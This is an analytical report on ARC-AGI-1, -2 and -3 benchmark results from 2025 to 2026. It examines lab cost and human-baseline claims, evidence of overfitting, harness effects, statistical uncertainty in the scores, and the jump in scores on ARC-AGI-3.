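OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2 Pro was the first model to pass 90% on ARC-AGI-1, and that it had cut the cost of achieving the o3 preview's performance by a factor of roughly 390. This claim appeared under the heading "ARC-AGI 2", although it concerned the older benchmark. In the post that Willison quoted, ARC Prize put the o3 preview at an estimated $4,500 per task for a score of 88%, and GPT-5.2 Pro at $11.64 per task for 90.5%. The ratio of the two costs is 387.

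The $11.64 is based on public prices, but the $4,500 is an estimate, because OpenAI never sold the o3 preview. Another estimate for the same 88% result was $20,000 per puzzle, which would make the fall in cost about 1,700-fold. The claimed 390-fold fall may therefore be too small, and the o3 estimate is too rough to support such an exact figure.

The size of the cost reduction also depends on which results are compared. In its cheaper configuration, the o3 preview scored 76% at an estimated $200 per task. Claude Opus 4.5 beat that score at $1.47 per task, a cost about 136 times lower. Three weeks before GPT-5.2 came out, Deep Think had nearly matched the preview's higher score at an estimated $44.26 per task, so Google had already cut the cost about 100-fold. OpenAI then cut it by a further factor of four.

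By any of these figures, the price fell enormously within a year. It would be a mistake to apply the same factor to ARC-AGI-2, because no earlier model had scored high enough on it to provide a baseline. The version of o3 that OpenAI released scored about 3%. It is also unclear how much of the drop reflects cheaper reasoning in general, because ARC-AGI-1's public puzzles had been online since 2019, and a model that has practised on similar puzzles may need fewer steps to find a rule.

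### The claim about the human baseline

On 23 December, Brockman wrote on X that GPT-5.2 had exceeded the human baseline on ARC-AGI-2. He gave no score or method, as Blockchain.News' *GPT-5.2 Exceeds Human Baseline on ARC-AGI-2* (2025) noted. Taken at face value, the claim conflicts with the verified results, in which both GPT-5.2 models scored below the 60% average ARC Prize had reported for its human testers.

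Brockman was probably referring to a new result from Poetiq. In an update dated 25 December, The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reported that Poetiq had reached 75% with GPT-5.2 at maximum effort, for less than $8 per task. Poetiq's chart compared this with the 60% average. Poetiq had run GPT-5.2 inside its own harness and measured the score itself on the public puzzles. Brockman's post, as reported, left out all of this. The choice of puzzles matters because Poetiq had also reported passing 60% on the public set in November, but the system that ARC Prize then tested on hidden puzzles scored 54%.

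GPT-5.2 may have passed the human average on its own, based on an estimate in a forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. A chart in the original ARC-AGI-2 paper shows that about 4.8 people solved the average semi-private puzzle. The post divides this by the nine or ten people who, according to ARC Prize, attempted each one, and gets a human average of 53% or lower, which would put GPT-5.2 Pro slightly ahead. But the number of attempts is doubtful. Chollet and colleagues later gave a range of two to ten people per puzzle. The original paper's average success rate of 75% would also imply fewer attempts than the post assumes, unless easier training puzzles raised that average, as the post suggests.

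In December 2025, GPT-5.2 by itself scored close to the average tester, and probably slightly below. Later models clearly scored above the average tester. Claude Opus 5, for example, scored 90.4% on the semi-private set in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

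## What the higher scores showed about AI reasoning

All four labs presented ARC-AGI scores as evidence that their models had become better at reasoning, and the case for this is strong. ARC Prize ran the tests itself on puzzles that the labs did not have. Each puzzle has its own rule, so a model could not simply have memorised the answers. Between July and December 2025, the best launch result rose from about 19 puzzles solved to about 65. GPT-5.2 Thinking solved more than three times as many puzzles as Grok 4 at a slightly lower cost per task, so higher spending doesn't explain the rise.

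A score on hidden puzzles can also rise because the model has practised on very similar puzzles or because software around the model helps it find the answers.

### ARC Prize's reading

In its December 2025 review, ARC Prize said the arrival of reasoning models was as important as the invention of language models. It wrote that reasoning models had shown "non-zero fluid intelligence" and could adapt to tasks some distance from those they were trained on, but that their reasoning was still tied to their knowledge. In its view, AI could reliably automate a type of task only if the model's training had covered the field well and there was a way to check the answers.

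Chollet and colleagues repeated this argument in January 2026. They cited AI's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and its perfect score at that year's top university programming contest, two fields with plenty of training material and checkable answers. A solver can also check a proposed rule for an ARC-AGI puzzle by trying it on the example grids. They wrote that human reasoning is not bound to knowledge the way AI reasoning is. This overstates the difference, since people also reason better in fields they know, but it fits these puzzles, which people solve without training.

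### Overfitting to hidden puzzles

Hidden puzzles stop a model from scoring well by memorising the public ones, but they offer less protection if the two sets are very similar. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), which introduced the next version of the benchmark, explains how a developer could exploit that similarity. The developer asks a model to invent puzzles in the same style and solve them, keeps the solutions that pass an automatic check, trains the model on the reasoning behind them, and repeats the process. After millions of puzzles, almost any hidden puzzle will resemble something the model has practised.

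In the made-up puzzle at the start of this report, colour determines which way a cell slides. A model that had practised on thousands of sliding puzzles would only have to check which colour goes which way, not discover that colour can control direction.

The 2025 ARC Prize contest suggests such practice works. The winning team, NVARC, relied heavily on generated training data and reached 24% on the fully private puzzles at $0.20 per task, using a far smaller model than the commercial ones. The team also trained its model further on each puzzle's examples during the test, so the generated data was not the only cause of its score.

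ARC Prize usually checks for overfitting by comparing a model's scores on the public and semi-private sets. This check would miss training on the whole family of puzzles, because a model trained that way would do equally well on both sets.

### The colour codes

ARC Prize believes that this kind of overfitting has happened with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Its main published evidence comes from its test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize sends models each grid as rows of digits, and its prompt mentions neither the benchmark nor any colours. Yet Deep Think's reasoning included the words "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC-AGI uses these colours for those digits, so the model had almost certainly learned the colour code in training.

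This doesn't show that Google deliberately trained for the test. ARC-AGI-1 has been online since 2019, and a model trained on public web pages could have learned the code from papers, software or forum posts. ARC Prize wrote that it could not tell whether the overfitting was incidental or intentional. The rules also allowed deliberate training on the public training puzzles, and Anthropic disclosed that it had trained Claude Opus 4.5 on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

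It is also unclear how much the overfitting helped. Knowing that 3 means green suggests that a model has seen ARC-AGI material, but it does not help the model find a rule. ARC Prize conceded that it did not know how much such exposure raised scores. The excerpt also comes from a single model, so it is weak evidence about OpenAI's, Anthropic's or xAI's models.

### Replacing the digits with symbols

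Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They replaced each digit in the public evaluation puzzles with a symbol to see whether GPT-5.2's scores would fall. For example, 0 became an exclamation mark and 3 became an at sign. The puzzles were otherwise unchanged. The group works at the Santa Fe Institute with Melanie Mitchell, who is also on ARC Prize's academic panel.

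| Public puzzles | Run | Score with digits | Score with symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 1 | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2 | 80.8% | 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1 | 22.5% | 16.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2 | 23.5% | 13.5% |

On average, GPT-5.2 lost about 8 points on ARC-AGI-2, or a third of its score, and 14 points on ARC-AGI-1. Its ARC-AGI-2 scores with digits were far below the 52.9% OpenAI announced, probably mainly because the researchers used medium reasoning effort. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison at maximum effort.

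Beger and colleagues concluded that GPT-5.2 had overfitted to the digits, though they called the experiment preliminary. Another plausible explanation is that models handle any grid of digits better than a grid of punctuation marks, because they see digits in all kinds of tables and code. Running the same test on grid problems unrelated to ARC-AGI would help distinguish between the two explanations.

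The experiment also can't measure the full effect of practice. GPT-5.2 kept about two thirds of its ARC-AGI-2 score without the familiar digits, so most of its success did not depend on them. But a model that had practised on similar rules could still recognise those rules in the new code.

### Right answers from the wrong rules

The same researchers also examined whether models find the rule a puzzle's designer intended. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles in the ARC-AGI format, each built around one idea such as "inside and outside". They asked OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to state a rule with each answer, and judged the rules by hand.

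When o3 was given the grids as digits and allowed to run code, it answered 76% of the problems correctly, slightly more than the 73% for people. However, about 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or was not the intended one. The share was about the same for Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people. In one problem, the answer was the colour in the middle. Claude instead took the rarest colours, sorted them by their code numbers and chose the second, which happened to be right.

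The comparison with people is rough because people saw pictures and the researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers. The result also may not apply to ARC-AGI-2. Its puzzles combine several rules, so an accidental rule is less likely to fit all the examples and still give the right output.

Accuracy can also understate how often a model finds the intended rule. When o3 received the grids as images, it produced the intended rule for 40% of the problems but the correct grid for only 29%.

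*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested whether five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could use a rule in different ways. After seeing a puzzle's examples, a model had to write a program for the rule, judge whether new pairs of grids followed it, invent a pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. On the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, the models produced the correct output grid 63% to 89% of the time but passed all five tests on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles.

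Part of that drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model with a 90% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 59% of the time if the results were independent. Still, models sometimes wrote a correct program for a rule and then misapplied the rule in another test. Each test ran in a separate conversation, so the model could not consult the program it had written.

The same models passed all five tests on only 1% to 8% of 50 new handmade puzzles. This shows that a correct grid is not enough to establish that a model understands the puzzle. However, the researchers mostly used low reasoning effort and did not measure how often people pass all five tests, so the results can't show how far the models fall short of people.

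There is also evidence that models form some general concepts. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles and studied openly available models whose internal workings they could inspect. Inside the models, puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, clustered together even when their exact rules differed. But the models did not apply these concepts reliably. The most accurate model solved 63% of the test grids, but each model solved all ten grids for fewer than 24% of the puzzles. These models were much smaller than the flagships the labs launched in late 2025.

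### Poetiq's harness

Poetiq's refinement harness raised Gemini 3 Pro's ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54%, and the cost per task from $0.81 to $31. Such harnesses check each proposed rule against the example grids, and the model revises any rule that gives a wrong output.

The harness added 23 points to Gemini 3 Pro's score without changing the model, about the same as GPT-5.2 Thinking's lead over Gemini 3 Pro. An ARC-AGI-2 score therefore depends on the model's reasoning effort, its tools and the software around it, as well as the model itself. Gemini 3 Pro may already have been able to find many of the rules, but unreliably, so that repeated checks caught its mistakes. Alternatively, the software may have supplied a part of reasoning that the model lacked, the ability to recognize when to reject an idea. Both explanations are probably partly true.

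The harness also seems to have narrowed the gap between models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about six points higher than Gemini 3 Pro without the harness. Poetiq reported that the two had similar accuracy with it, although Opus 4.5 cost about twice as much per task.

Chollet and colleagues noted that existing harnesses were built for particular kinds of task, so a gain on these puzzles might not carry over to other work. They also expected AI companies to build more general harnesses into their own services. Outsiders would then struggle to tell whether a new model had scored higher because it reasoned better or because its maker had added more checking around it.

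### Measurement error

ARC Prize uses only 120 puzzles and a single run, so chance noticeably affects the scores. If a model can solve a share *p* of all such puzzles, the standard error of its score on *n* of them is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 53% on 120 puzzles, that is √(0.53 × 0.47/120), or about 4.6 percentage points. The model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 62%, a range that includes the 60% average ARC Prize first reported for its human testers.

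The gap between two models' scores has a larger error than either score alone, because both scores are uncertain. The table gives this error for some of the 2025 launches, treating the scores as independent.

| Comparison | Gap in points | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro over GPT-5.2 Thinking | 1.3 | 6.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 over Gemini 3 Pro | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking over Gemini 3 Deep Think | 7.8 | 6.4 |
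| GPT-5.2 Thinking over Gemini 3 Pro | 21.8 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro over Grok 4 | 38.3 | 5.6 |

A score gap of less than about two standard errors could easily be due to chance. The rise from Grok 4 to GPT-5.2 is far too large to be chance, so the overall progress was real. The ranking of models released within weeks of each other is much less certain, especially between the two GPT-5.2 models.

Companies also tend to announce the best of several scores. If ARC Prize tests a model at four levels of reasoning effort, the highest score is likely to be partly due to luck.

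Comparing models puzzle by puzzle could reduce the uncertainty. All the models face the same 120 puzzles, and only those that one model solves and the other fails help show which is better. GPT-5.2 Thinking solved about 63 puzzles and Deep Think about 54. If both models solved 50 of the same puzzles, GPT-5.2 would have solved 13 of the 17 on which they differed, and the standard error of the gap would fall from 6.4 to 3.4 points. If they had only 40 in common, the standard error would be 5.0 points, and the lead could still easily be luck.

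Outsiders can't make this comparison because ARC Prize publishes puzzle-by-puzzle results only for the public sets. In the results on its Claude Opus 5 page, for example, the model solved 114 of the 120 public puzzles at maximum effort and 109 at high effort. It solved eight only at maximum effort and three only at high effort, a split that could easily arise by chance. ARC Prize could publish the same counts for hidden puzzles without revealing the puzzles.

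Repeated runs would help too. In the *PotARCin* experiments, GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 of the 400 puzzles in one run and 188 in another. It did so in both runs on only 146, so the result changed for 81 puzzles even though the totals were close.

### Later scores on ARC-AGI-2

Scores kept rising in 2026. In February, Google released an upgraded Deep Think that scored 84.6%, a result ARC Prize had verified, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 95.8%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, scored 61.3%, above the 2025 launch record.

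These results make it very unlikely that the 2025 gains were due to chance. They don't show why the models improved, because better reasoning and more practice on similar puzzles would both raise ARC-AGI-2 scores. A test in a different format is more useful for finding the cause.

### The change of format in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do, work out the goal, and apply what it learned to harder levels. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize found that people could solve every game, while the leading AI systems scored below 1%.

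Only a month after Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, no leading model could cope with the new format of ARC-AGI-3. This supported ARC Prize's view that the models' reasoning was tied to what they knew. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 recorded games and reasoning traces from two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models often noticed what an action did but failed to work out the wider rule. They also mistook unfamiliar games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and wasted moves on the wrong theory.

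Scores then rose very quickly, as these figures from ARC Prize's results show.

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | September | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 94.2% | 99.1% |
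| GPT-6.2 | November | 95.8% | 100% |

The test setup accounts for part of this rise. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model. It scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% in a setup that used OpenAI's own tools to preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. ARC Prize's results table does not list the setup for each score, but its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches the score from the second setup, and the highest November scores probably come from similar setups.

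The same issue affects GPT-5.6's low score. OpenAI reported 38.3% with similar settings, compared with 7.8% in ARC Prize's test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Chollet accepted general settings that any customer can use, if the company reports them clearly, but ruled out software made for the benchmark. Poetiq's harness was tailored to ARC-AGI puzzles, so it would probably fail that standard.

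OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 at 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised the widespread comparison of that score with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, which came from the standard setup, and acknowledged that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same mistake. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, so a fair comparison still shows an enormous gain in two months.

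These results give the labs real support. Within about six months, their models went from almost complete failure to near-perfect scores in an unfamiliar format. With OpenAI's tools, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep separating people from AI, but conceded that this was wrong for the leading models.

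ARC Prize's more cautious interpretation of ARC-AGI-2 also still holds. In November 2026, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored far above GPT-5.2 on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. A high score on the puzzles therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can explore and learn in a new setting, even if the best models can now do both. Practice on similar games may have helped the leading models, but ARC Prize did not examine that possibility in its analysis of GPT-6 Astra. It called the model's result meaningful progress towards generalization but declined to call the model AGI, partly because the games have fixed rules and definite goals that much of the real world lacks.
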